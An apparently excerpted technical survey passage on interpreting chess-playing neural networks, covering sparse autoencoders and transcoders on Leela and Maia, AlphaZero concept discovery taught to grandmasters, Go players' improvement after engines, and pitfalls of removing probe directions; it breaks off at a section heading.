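Researchers could measure the effect of interactions by giving the same concept scores to a more flexible model, such as a small neural network, and testing it on new positions. Suppose the weighted sum has an r² of 0.60 and the flexible model reaches 0.75. The gain of 0.15 must come from interactions between the concepts or from curved relationships that a weighted sum can't represent. If the flexible model had enough training data, the remaining 0.25 would mostly reflect information missing from the concept scores.

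To estimate the role of tactics, researchers could calculate the concepts after playing out all captures and checks, and see how much the error falls. Testing only quiet positions would be simpler, but a change in r² would be hard to interpret because the variance of the value would also be different. Average squared error would be a better comparison.

It is harder to tell whether the error comes from crude labels or missing concepts. Strong players could rate king safety in a few thousand positions, and their ratings could replace Stockfish's score. If the error drops, the old label caused at least part of it. If it doesn't, the players' ratings may miss the same things as Stockfish's score, or the missing information may have nothing to do with the king. Adding passed pawns and the other omitted terms would show how much of the gap comes from familiar concepts.

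Examining the value formula's largest errors one by one, as McGrath and colleagues did with their probe's mistakes, could also reveal what those errors have in common, including properties that nobody had thought to put on the list.

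## Finding features without human labels

A probe or a regression formula can test only the concepts that someone has thought to define, so it misses any other property that the network relies on. With unsupervised methods, researchers first look for patterns that recur in the activations, then study the positions where each pattern is strong and try to name it.

### Factorising AlphaZero's activations

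McGrath and colleagues tried this with non-negative matrix factorisation. For one position and one block, they arranged the activations as a matrix Z, with 64 rows for the squares and 256 columns for the channels, and approximated it as

Z ≈ ΩF

where neither Ω nor F has negative entries. F contains 36 factors, each a fixed pattern across the 256 channels, and Ω gives the amount of each factor on each square. The researchers fitted the factors to 10,000 random positions by minimising the squared error.

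Each factor can be drawn as a map of the board. One factor in the first block marks squares that a piece could reach by moving diagonally towards the upper right, but only up to three squares away, so the network needs several blocks to work out longer moves. A factor in the third block counts the enemy pieces that can move to each square, which would help in calculating exchanges.

The 20 blocks have 36 factors each, or 720 in total. Most factors in the later blocks remain unexplained, perhaps because 36 is the wrong number per block or because these factors are too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier blocks. If a block uses more than 36 concepts, the method has to merge or omit some.

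### Sparse autoencoders

A network may represent more concepts than it has channels by giving each concept a direction in its activations instead of its own channel. Researchers call this superposition. It works as long as only a few concepts are active at once, but it means a single channel can respond to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these directions. It converts a list of activations **x** into a longer list of features **f**, most of them zero, and then reconstructs **x** from the features:

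**f** = ReLU(W_e(**x** − **b**_d) + **b**_e)

**x̂** = W_d **f** + **b**_d

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. Training adjusts the weights W and constants **b** to minimise

‖**x** − **x̂**‖₂ + λ‖**f**‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the total activity of the features. The formula contains no chess concepts. Jiao and colleagues used this method to turn 1,024 activations in Maia-2 into 16,384 features.

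A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features mean anything. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) built a test for this using board games, because a program can check what is on the board. They studied a small language model trained to predict the next character in the move records of 16 million human chess games. The model has no value head and never receives the board position as input, but 99.8% of its moves are legal.

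The benchmark has about 900 yes/no properties. Of these, 768 state that a particular kind of piece stands on a particular square, and the others include pins, forks and which squares are under attack. The researchers compare each feature with each property using two measures. Precision is the share of the feature's activations for which the property holds, and recall is the share of cases with the property in which the feature is active. The F1 score combines them:

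F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Coverage is the F1 score of the best feature for each property, averaged over the properties. For the 768 piece placements, the best sparse autoencoder reached 0.48, compared with 0.98 for linear probes. When the researchers instead combined all the features with at least 95% precision, they reconstructed the board with an F1 score of 0.85. A feature often stands for a combination, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. Such a feature predicts each piece precisely but misses most of the other boards where one of them appears.

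Karvonen and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the same model with random weights. The results for six of the other properties show why this comparison is needed:

| Property | Linear probe | Best sparse feature | Best sparse feature, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player to move has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
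| The player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Without any labels, the autoencoder found a feature for en passant, a rare pawn capture that is legal for only one move. The score for having both bishops is similar, but it is weak evidence of a learned feature because an autoencoder on the random model does almost as well. That autoencoder can probably use the length of the game so far, since players usually still have both bishops early on.

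Probes show that the model's activations contain almost complete information about whether the player can give check, yet no single sparse feature isolates it. A concept that is missing from a set of sparse features may therefore still be in the network. The benchmark also depends on a list of human concepts, so features that represent anything else don't raise the score.

### Comparing good and bad continuations

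Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, adapted the method to look for features related to plans in one of Leela's convolutional networks. The autoencoder takes in activations from two positions at a time, the current one and one a few moves later. The later position comes from either the best line or a worse one. Poupart divided the features into common features **c** and differentiating features **d**, and added the penalty

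‖**c**⁺ − **c**⁻‖₁ + ‖**d**⁺ ⊙ **d**⁻‖₁

where + marks the best line, − marks the worse line, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The first term is zero when the common features are the same for both lines. The second is zero when no differentiating feature is active in both.

The separation between differentiating and common features hardly worked. With a successful separation, a probe could have distinguished the two kinds of line easily from the differentiating features and not at all from the common ones. The probe's F1 score was 0.566 with the differentiating features, 0.537 with the common ones, and 0.578 with both. Guessing would score about 0.5 if both kinds of line were equally frequent. Poupart describes two features, one apparently related to the safety of pieces and one to threats by a rook, but selected both by hand.

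### Sparse replacements for a whole transformer

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete decomposition of a chess network so far. Lin and colleagues studied BT4, a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 1,024 activations per square. In each layer, attention moves information between squares, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each square's activations separately. They trained a sparse substitute for both the attention and the MLP in each layer.

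The substitute for the MLP is a transcoder:

**z** = TopK(W_E **x** + **b**_E)

**ŷ** = W_D **z** + **b**_D

Here **x** is the MLP's input for one square, and **ŷ** is the transcoder's prediction of the MLP's output. TopK keeps the 30 largest of 16,384 values and sets the rest to zero. A sparse autoencoder reproduces its input activations, while a transcoder imitates a step of the network's computation, so the transcoder's features show which properties of the input lead to which changes in the output.

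The substitute for attention is called Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention. On square i, a Lorsa feature has the activation

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (**w** · **x**_j)

The product **w** · **x**_j is a single number computed from square j, and A_ij is the weight that square i gives to square j. The feature adds a fixed direction, multiplied by z_i, to the activations of square i. A Lorsa feature moves only one number, whereas an ordinary attention head moves many at once and may do several unrelated jobs. Each term in the sum shows how much one square contributed, so a researcher can see, for example, that a feature is active on h7 because of a bishop on d3. Each layer again has 16,384 of these features, with 30 active per square.

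The substitutes explain more than 60% of the variance in the output of every part they replace, but the attention substitutes do worse in the middle layers, so features may miss a considerable part of the computation there. Lin and colleagues test a feature's effect by adding its direction to the original network's activations or subtracting it from them, so the network still performs any computation that the substitutes miss.

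### Checking what a feature means

Three chess players, two rated above 2000 and one above 1000, rated the consistency of each feature's strongest activations from 1 to 5. The average was 4.15 for transcoder features, 3.73 for Lorsa features and 2.05 for ordinary MLP neurons. The players didn't see which squares had contributed to a Lorsa feature, which may have lowered its score. They also rated complexity, which scored 2.25 for transcoder features, 2.54 for Lorsa features and 1.45 for neurons, so greater complexity doesn't explain the neurons' low consistency.

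A high rating shows that a feature's strongest activations have something in common. It doesn't show that a particular description is right, or that it fits weaker activations. Lin and colleagues therefore wrote a rule for each of 21 features and measured its precision and recall, counting a feature as active on a square above 10% of its maximum. These are ten of them:

| Interpretation | Layer | Precision | Recall |
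|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy knight | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Squares an enemy rook covers along its row | 1 | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Square where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 2 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Piece that a pawn can capture | 7 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares of the same colour as the king's square | 8 | 100% | 8.6% |
| Square where the queen or a rook can give check | 14 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Square the predicted move starts from | 15 | 88.0% | 1.7% |
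| Square the predicted move goes to | 15 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| High value | 15 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Low value | 15 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

Precision is hard to judge without knowing how often the rule would hold by chance. Only one square in 64 is the predicted destination, so 99.2% precision is very strong evidence. The same precision would be weaker evidence for a rule that a square has the same colour as the king's square, because half of all squares do.

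Low recall usually means the description is too broad. The feature for the starting square is active in fewer than 2% of the cases its rule covers, so it must respond to some narrower kind of move. Lin and colleagues attribute such cases to feature splitting, in which several sparse features divide a broad concept. This is plausible, but confirming it would require finding the other features and showing that together they cover the remaining cases.

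The rules for the "high value" and "low value" features refer to the network's own predicted value, so a feature that matches its rule doesn't necessarily show that the network has a general concept of a winning or losing position. The "high value" feature should be active on every square when the predicted value is above 0.8 (an expected score above 90%), and the "low value" feature when it is below −0.8. If the network wrongly gave a drawn position a value of 0.9, an activation of the "high value" feature would still count as correct.

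These features correlate with the estimate but don't explain it. They come from the last layer, which feeds the value head, so that layer has to contain some signal of this kind. A recall of 41.6% means the "high value" feature is inactive on more than half of the squares where its rule expects it, so other features must carry some of the information. Lin and colleagues measured how features affect move probabilities, not the value head, so their results don't show how much either feature contributes to the value.

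### A missed checkmate

Without search, BT4 solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles. Lin and colleagues examined a position in which its policy head ranks the mating move second. White's queen on h3 can take a pawn on h7 with checkmate, supported by a bishop on d3. The policy head gives this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn move that captures a knight on g7 with check and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

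Lin and colleagues found three Lorsa features, in the second, eighth and ninth layers, that carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking this transfer in all three lowered the probability of the mating move to 23.4%. Subtracting the features' directions at twice their normal strength lowered it to 0.7%. Subtracting a feature's contribution once removes it, so subtracting it twice pushes the activations in the opposite direction. The larger drop shows that these directions can control the move, but it exaggerates how much the network normally depends on the three features. The researchers justify the stronger intervention by arguing that similar features in other layers compensate for the removed ones.

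The knight on g7 blocks Black's rook on f7 from defending h7, so the feature for squares covered by an enemy rook is active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square, the probability of the mating move dropped to 9.3%. Several features related to queen attacks on h7 weakened or disappeared.

They then looked for the reason for the network's hesitation and found that a white pawn on g2 matters a great deal, although it plays no part in the mate. They removed the pawn from the board, and in a separate test removed only the feature that detects it on g2:

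| Move | Original position | Pawn removed | Pawn feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the network overrates White's defences. The g2 pawn protects the queen on h3 and shields the king, which they say makes a slower move look good enough. Removing the pawn feature reduced a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%. That later feature tends to be more active when the queen is protected. A feature for checks by an enemy rook or queen also moved from g2 to g7.

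There is strong evidence that the pawn causes the hesitation, but weaker evidence for the explanation. Subtracting the queen-exchange feature at twice its strength raised the probability of the mating move by only 3.6 percentage points, and copying the feature for checks to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. Removing the pawn feature changed the probability of the mating move by about 62 points, so most of its effect must arise in some other way. Subtracting the queen-exchange feature also made the capture on d7 more likely, whereas removing the pawn made it much less likely.

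Removing the pawn also takes away the protection of the queen on h3, so a move that leaves the queen there may be worse than before. The network could be responding correctly to this change. If so, its near-certainty about the mating move wouldn't show that it had overrated the defence in the original position.

Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two preferred moves over many positions. The two sets shared about 13 features on average, and about three when the network strongly preferred one move. The network thus seems to evaluate candidate moves largely in parallel, and the hesitation in the example is a competition between mostly separate sets of features.

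### How many features have an interpretation

The decomposition of BT4 has 491,520 features, with 16,384 transcoder features and 16,384 Lorsa features in each of 15 layers. Of these, 21 have published rule checks, or about one in 23,000. Lin and colleagues interpret others in their case studies, but they don't report what share of the features they can explain, and they acknowledge that some are still difficult to interpret.

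Monroe and colleagues come closer to an unbiased sample. They trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on the fourth and fifth layers of an early version of Maia-3 and annotated the first 20 features in each layer. The features are in arbitrary order, so this selection doesn't favour the clearest ones. Many correspond to tactics such as forks and pins, and some made sense only once the researchers could see which squares activated them. But the researchers chose these two layers partly because they seemed the most interpretable, and 40 features are at most half a percent of the total. Monroe and colleagues call the results preliminary and give no success rate.

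A feature without a name could be a concept that humans lack, a fragment of a familiar one, or a product of errors in the reconstruction. Language models can't yet reliably tell these apart. Lin and colleagues found that the models struggled to interpret features even when given the position and the active squares.

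## Chess concepts that humans did not have

A feature that nobody can name might represent something human players have never noticed. One test is to show strong players examples and see whether their play changes. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguish its plans from the alternatives it rejected. They kept the directions that a weaker network could learn and that seemed foreign to human games, then turned them into puzzles for four grandmasters.

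The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge, which must be useful for some task and contain nothing irrelevant. This is stricter than McGrath and colleagues' definition, which counts any function of the position as a concept. The researchers represent each concept as a vector with few non-zero entries. They were interested in concepts that appear over a sequence of moves, such as a plan to transfer pieces from one side of the board to the other, rather than properties of a single position, such as having a bishop pair.

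### From rejected lines to a concept vector

The method starts with positions that AlphaZero learned to handle late in training. Schut and colleagues took two versions of the network 75 Elo points apart, a gap that gives the stronger one an expected score of about 61%. They searched AlphaZero's own games for positions where the two policy heads favored different moves. Both versions already play the basics well, so their differences are likely to involve more advanced concepts. The two versions could also favor different moves that are equally good, as different AlphaZero training runs did in the Ruy Lopez.

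The researchers then ran AlphaZero's tree search on each position. The chosen line is the sequence of moves and replies that the search ranks highest. A rejected line is another path through the same tree, with a lower value estimate or fewer visits. If the two had similar values and visit counts, the researchers discarded the pair, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also used rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line after one or more moves, which gave them more comparisons per position.

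Let **z**⁺_t be the activations of one layer at step t of the chosen line, and **z**⁻_t,j the activations at the same step of a rejected line that branches off at step j. The concept vector **v** is the solution to

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v**ᵀ**z**⁺_t ≥ **v**ᵀ**z**⁻_t,j for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T − 5

where T is the length of the line. The chosen line must score at least as high on the concept as every rejected line, at every step. As in McGrath and colleagues' probes, the L1 norm keeps most of the weights at zero. The problem is convex, which means that a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. For concepts that concern only the side making the plan, they use every second position.

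A vector of zeros satisfies all these inequalities and has the smallest possible norm, so a working version of the program has to require a margin, for example that the chosen line scores higher by at least 1. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with these values:

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 2) |
| 2 | (4, 0, 3) | (2, 0, 2) |

With a margin of 1, the solution is **v** = (0.5, 0, 0). The chosen line then scores 1.5 and 2, and the rejected line 0.5 and 1. The second and third activations also differ between the lines at one step each, but giving them any weight would only increase the norm.

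A layer of AlphaZero has 16,384 activations, while a line of 15 half-moves with ten branching points gives only about 150 inequalities, so some vector will nearly always satisfy them, whether or not it represents anything. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their vectors fit only one position or represent concepts that players already know.

A direction that only tracks AlphaZero's value estimate would also satisfy most of the inequalities in most positions, because AlphaZero chooses lines that lead to positions with a higher value. Such a direction would reflect AlphaZero's high evaluation of the line without explaining it.

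The researchers tested the method on concepts they could label to check that it can find meaningful directions. At layer 19, the inequalities held on 99% of new examples for the presence of a type of piece, 92% for the themes of the Strategic Test Suite, and 76% for Stockfish's terms. The method can therefore recover known concepts from labelled positions, but this doesn't show that the vectors it finds without labels are equally meaningful.

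A short forum post, *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, compares the approach with work by Burns and colleagues, who used contrasting pairs to find directions in language models that correlate with truth. Chess has an advantage because the tree search looks further ahead than the network and can rank the two members of each pair.

### Teaching a weaker network

Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept was useful by trying to teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each concept, they searched a collection of positions for prototypes, which are positions where the concept's vector scores the chosen line above a rejected one at every step. They then randomly split the prototypes into a training set and a test set.

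The student is the latest saved version of the network that prefers the same move as the finished AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to reduce

loss = Σ KL(π_teacher, π_student)

over the training prototypes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policy heads give every move the same probability. The researchers then counted how often student and teacher preferred the same move in the test prototypes. In the examples they show, the student came from training step 16,000. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it played the test positions at a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

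Training on any positions from a stronger network might help, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved significantly less on the concept's test positions than those trained on the prototypes. But they also improved less on random test positions, even though they had trained on random positions. Training on the prototypes must therefore have a more general benefit as well, perhaps because they are richer or clearer examples of good play. Training a student on one discovered concept and testing it on another would show how much of the improvement is specific to the concept.

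This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues link the figure to their rule for choosing the student, so it isn't the share of concepts that a student tried and failed to learn. The rule probably helps exclude the value direction described above, because that direction fits positions of every kind, and an early network would already find AlphaZero's move in many of them.

### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

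Every grandmaster may already know a useful concept. To estimate which concepts are new, the researchers compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmaster games, using 17,184 positions. They ran both sets through AlphaZero and calculated the rank of the resulting activations, the number of independent directions needed to describe them all.

| | Input | Layer 19, end of the trunk | Layer 20, value head | Layer 21, value head | Layer 23, policy head |
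|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's activations span 412 more directions (about 5%) for positions from its own games than for positions from human games. Schut and colleagues treat the number of directions, or rank, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, and they take the difference as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain some concepts that human games lack. They don't think a greater variety of positions explains the difference, because the rank of the input is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games.

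The input rank, however, is a poor measure of variety. A single position has 736 possible piece-square combinations, because pawns never stand on the first or last row. Both input ranks are close to 736, which may only reflect that almost every piece appeared on almost every square in both samples. The samples could still differ greatly in how the pieces are arranged. A higher rank at layer 19 shows that AlphaZero's games produce activations in more directions, but not that any of those directions is a concept or that the network uses it.

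The two samples hardly differ in the value head. At layer 20, both reach the maximum, so the comparison couldn't have revealed a difference there. The researchers searched for new concepts only in layer 19 and the policy head. Layer 19 feeds both heads, so a concept found there might affect the value estimate, but the comparison gives no reason to think that the value head has its own concepts.

For individual concepts, the researchers extracted the main directions of each set of activations, **u**ᵢʰ for human games and **u**ᵢᵃ for AlphaZero's. They tried to rebuild the concept vector from the first k directions of each set and compared the errors:

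novelty = min_β ‖**v** − Σᵢ βᵢ**u**ᵢʰ‖² − min_γ ‖**v** − Σᵢ γᵢ**u**ᵢᵃ‖²

The score is the error left by the human directions minus the error left by AlphaZero's, so errors of 0.40 and 0.38 give a score of 0.02. A concept passes if its score is positive, however small, for every k tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates after both filters.

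The filter is a weak test of whether a concept is new to people. The vectors come from positions in AlphaZero's games, so directions taken from those games have an advantage. Both sets of activations also come from AlphaZero, so the "human" directions describe how AlphaZero represents positions that humans reach, not how humans think about them. If a grandmaster understood an idea but rarely got the chance to play it, the filter would wrongly count it as novel. The filter could also reject an idea that humans have never understood if it applies to positions they often reach.

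### A queen retreat and a provoked pawn

One of the prototypes is a position where White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king on f8. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and try to break through. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 so it can regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to reorganise, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

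Another prototype shows more clearly how much a plan can depend on one detail. On move 9, the grandmaster given this puzzle developed a bishop to e3, a natural move that helps control the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, Black attacks it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

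The position of Black's h-pawn matters because of a queen sacrifice a few moves later. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures the pawn now there. Black then moves a knight to g4, exposing the queen to attack by a bishop. White takes the knight, lets the bishop capture the queen, and then recaptures the bishop. White has given up a queen, worth nine points by the textbook values, for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, worth seven in total. White still stands better if Black's pawn is on h6, because the black king is vulnerable, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is on h7.

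A third position illustrates the same concept as the bishop move. AlphaZero moves its queen to d2, which prevents a black knight from going to e4 and protects f4. The move also prepares a pawn sacrifice on b4, even though White's king is on b1. The grandmaster considered the queen move useful but the pawn sacrifice "not natural".

Both of these last two positions involve a quiet move that improves White's pieces and prepares an unusual sacrifice, but Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be clear what makes them examples of a single concept for AlphaZero. To clarify this, they estimated how the new vector relates to the vectors for known concepts. It had positive links to White's space and to recaptures, but space also had a negative link in the opposite direction. They explain the negative link by saying that White can gain space more easily when it has little to begin with. Because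 this explanation allows for both signs, it isn't a strong test of what the vector means.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, questions whether the grandmaster lacked a concept in the bishop position and argues that AlphaZero found the move because it calculates better. Human players know the idea of provoking a weakness, but they may consider it and reject it because they miss one critical move, in this case leaving the queen to be captured. The post adds that weighing several ideas against each other is often harder than finding them.

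Comparing the two pawn positions supports this explanation. They look almost identical, and no general principle about provoking weaknesses would reveal that the queen sacrifice works in one and fails in the other, so a player would have to calculate it. However, a concept can also help a player choose which lines to calculate, and the blog post's argument does not rule out that AlphaZero has better concepts of that kind.

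### Puzzles for four grandmasters

The Lichess post names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but Schut and colleagues report the scores anonymously. Kramnik had already judged AlphaZero's games for McGrath and colleagues, so at least one participant knew its style before the study began.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles per concept by choosing a move and describing their reasoning. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, so neither set was systematically harder. They never told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

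A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, although nearly half of the total gain came from one player who had started at zero and so could not have scored lower. The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. For the concept in the bishop and queen positions, the score rose from zero to two out of four.

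The average gain per concept was 0.85 puzzles. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average about seven standard errors above zero. But if the 13 concepts are the sample, the standard error must be at least 0.32, because gains come in whole puzzles and the results were eight gains, three ties and two losses, with a net gain of 11 puzzles. The average is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which still suggests an improvement. A simpler test that ignores the size of the changes gives weaker evidence. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur 11% of the time.

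Even a real improvement could have several causes. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might have learned to distrust the obvious move in the next set. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and argue that such experienced players already look for unusual ideas routinely. But these players also knew that the puzzles came from AlphaZero, and after the second phase they knew much better what kind of answer to expect.

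The explanation in the Lichess post, weaker calculation, accounts for the low scores in the first phase better than for the rise in the third, because nobody's ability to calculate improves much over a few dozen puzzles. Scores would be expected to rise if the players had learned either the concepts or a general sense of the kind of moves AlphaZero plays.

The researchers report no control group that could separate these two explanations. With the student network, they compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions. They could have done the same with the grandmasters by having half of them study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before the final puzzles. But with only four players, each working on different concepts, even this comparison would have been imprecise.

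The scoring also rewards players for imitating AlphaZero. A move that is almost as good as AlphaZero's counts as a failure, and a player who guesses AlphaZero's move for the wrong reason gets full credit. Another strong engine could have measured how much expected score each chosen move lost, which would show whether the players were making better decisions or just choosing moves more like AlphaZero's.

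The players' written comments help a little. They called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and said some positions contained "something new" but were very complicated. These comments show that the solutions surprised and impressed some of the best players in the world, but not that the players saw a common idea behind the puzzles for a given concept.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require larger samples. They say the discovered concepts often combine known ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. They think AlphaZero gives less weight to material than humans do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They also suggest that human players exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy, whereas AlphaZero trains to play optimally.

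### What Go players learned from engines

The evidence from Go covers many more players but is less specific about what they learned. In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, with moves that seemed to violate long-standing traditions. The most famous is move 37 of the second game. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose it.

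Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They found that decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that hadn't appeared before, and this novelty became associated with higher quality. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to break with traditional strategies and explore.

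The timing of the improvement fits this account. *Computers and chess masters* describes an analysis by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of Go moves stayed fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points within two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

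Timing alone can't rule out other changes in how professionals trained. *Computers and chess masters* also describes a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. Military service may have affected their practice in other ways, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized one. It is still better evidence that access to an engine caused the improvement than anything in the grandmaster study.

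The Go results don't show whether professionals learned concepts or only moves. Since 2017, human moves have matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero much more often than before. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* interprets this as a sign that people copy the program's solutions and pass them on. A copied move can also count as novel if no professional had played it before, so novelty could rise even if players were memorising many moves, especially in the opening, where the same positions recur. To show that players had learned a concept, researchers would need to see better decisions in unfamiliar positions where the same idea applies. The grandmaster study tested this, but with far fewer players.

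### Words for new concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles partly to avoid describing the concepts. Any description in ordinary language uses words for ideas people already have, so it makes a new concept sound like a mixture of old ones. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for new words more generally in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*.

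A combination of familiar ideas can still be a concept. A fork is two attacks at once, but chess players find the word useful because the pattern recurs and calls for similar moves. One of AlphaZero's plans could deserve a name for the same reason. That depends on whether the positions that share a concept vector also share something a player can recognise, and the evidence from the grandmaster study is weakest on this point.

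Researchers could test whether players have learned to tell two discovered concepts apart, even if nobody can yet put the difference into words. They could give players a few prototypes of each concept, under invented names, and ask them to sort new positions into the two groups. Both groups would contain surprising moves, so players who had only learned to expect such moves from AlphaZero would do no better than chance. Players who sorted the positions correctly would have learned to recognise a difference between the concepts.

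## Testing whether a network uses an encoded concept

A probe can read a concept that the network never uses to choose its moves or estimate a position's value.

One reason is that a network can still encode information it no longer uses. AlphaZero's residual blocks carry their input forward, so a fact that only the first five blocks need may still be readable in the fifteenth.

The network may also use something that merely tends to accompany the concept. For example, it might count the squares each side's pieces attack. A probe could predict king safety fairly well from this count, because active pieces often threaten the enemy king. McGrath and colleagues call such a substitute a confounder. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't reveal the confounder if it is correlated with the concept there too.

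*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) distinguishes between containing, learning and using a model. A network contains a model of some part of the world if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can recover it from the activations. The model is learned if no equally simple function can recover it from the input. The network uses the model if the model's state is enough to determine the output. This last condition is too strict for a single chess concept, since no one expects material alone to determine AlphaZero's value estimate. A more suitable test is whether the output changes when a researcher changes the encoded concept and leaves everything else the same.

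Good play doesn't show that a network uses an encoded concept either. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, without any real model of the game. Similarly, the Hex program's success on behavioural tests doesn't show which activations produced its moves. To find out, researchers have to change the activations, which they do by removing a direction, patching or steering.

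### Removing a direction

Let **h** be a layer's activations and **w** the weights of a probe for some concept. Removing the probe's direction gives

**h**′ = **h** − (**w** · **h**)**w** / |**w**|²

The probe's weighted sum **w** · **h**′ is then zero in every position. If the output stays the same, the network probably wasn't using that direction.

A layer with only two activations shows what can go wrong. Suppose the first activation is the material lead plus king safety, and the second is king safety alone. With a lead of 2 and king safety of 1, **h** = (3, 1). A probe can recover the lead by subtracting the second activation from the first, so **w** = (1, −1), **w** · **h** = 2 and |**w**|² = 2. Removal gives

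**h**′ = (3, 1) − (2/2) × (1, −1) = (2, 2)

The probe's reading of the material lead is now zero, as intended. But the second activation has risen from 1 to 2, so later layers that use it to measure king safety will get too high a reading. This error could account for all of a change in the value. Subtracting 2 from the first activation alone would have removed the lead without changing the king safety reading, but that can't be worked out from the probe's weights. They show how to read a concept from the activations, which can differ from how the activations change when the concept does.

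The probe's constant can cause another error. If the probe estimates the lead as **w** · **h** − 4, then reducing **w** · **h** to zero makes the position look four pawns worse than even. Researchers can avoid this by setting the weighted sum to its average m over many positions:

**h**′ = **h** − (**w** · **h** − m)**w** / |**w**|²

Removal can also miss a concept that the network does use. A probe with an L1 penalty may read only one of several copies of the concept, and removing that probe's direction leaves the other copies intact. A researcher should therefore train a new probe on the edited activations and, if it still finds the concept, remove the new probe's direction too. But each further removal risks damaging other information in the activations.

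### The pinned queen

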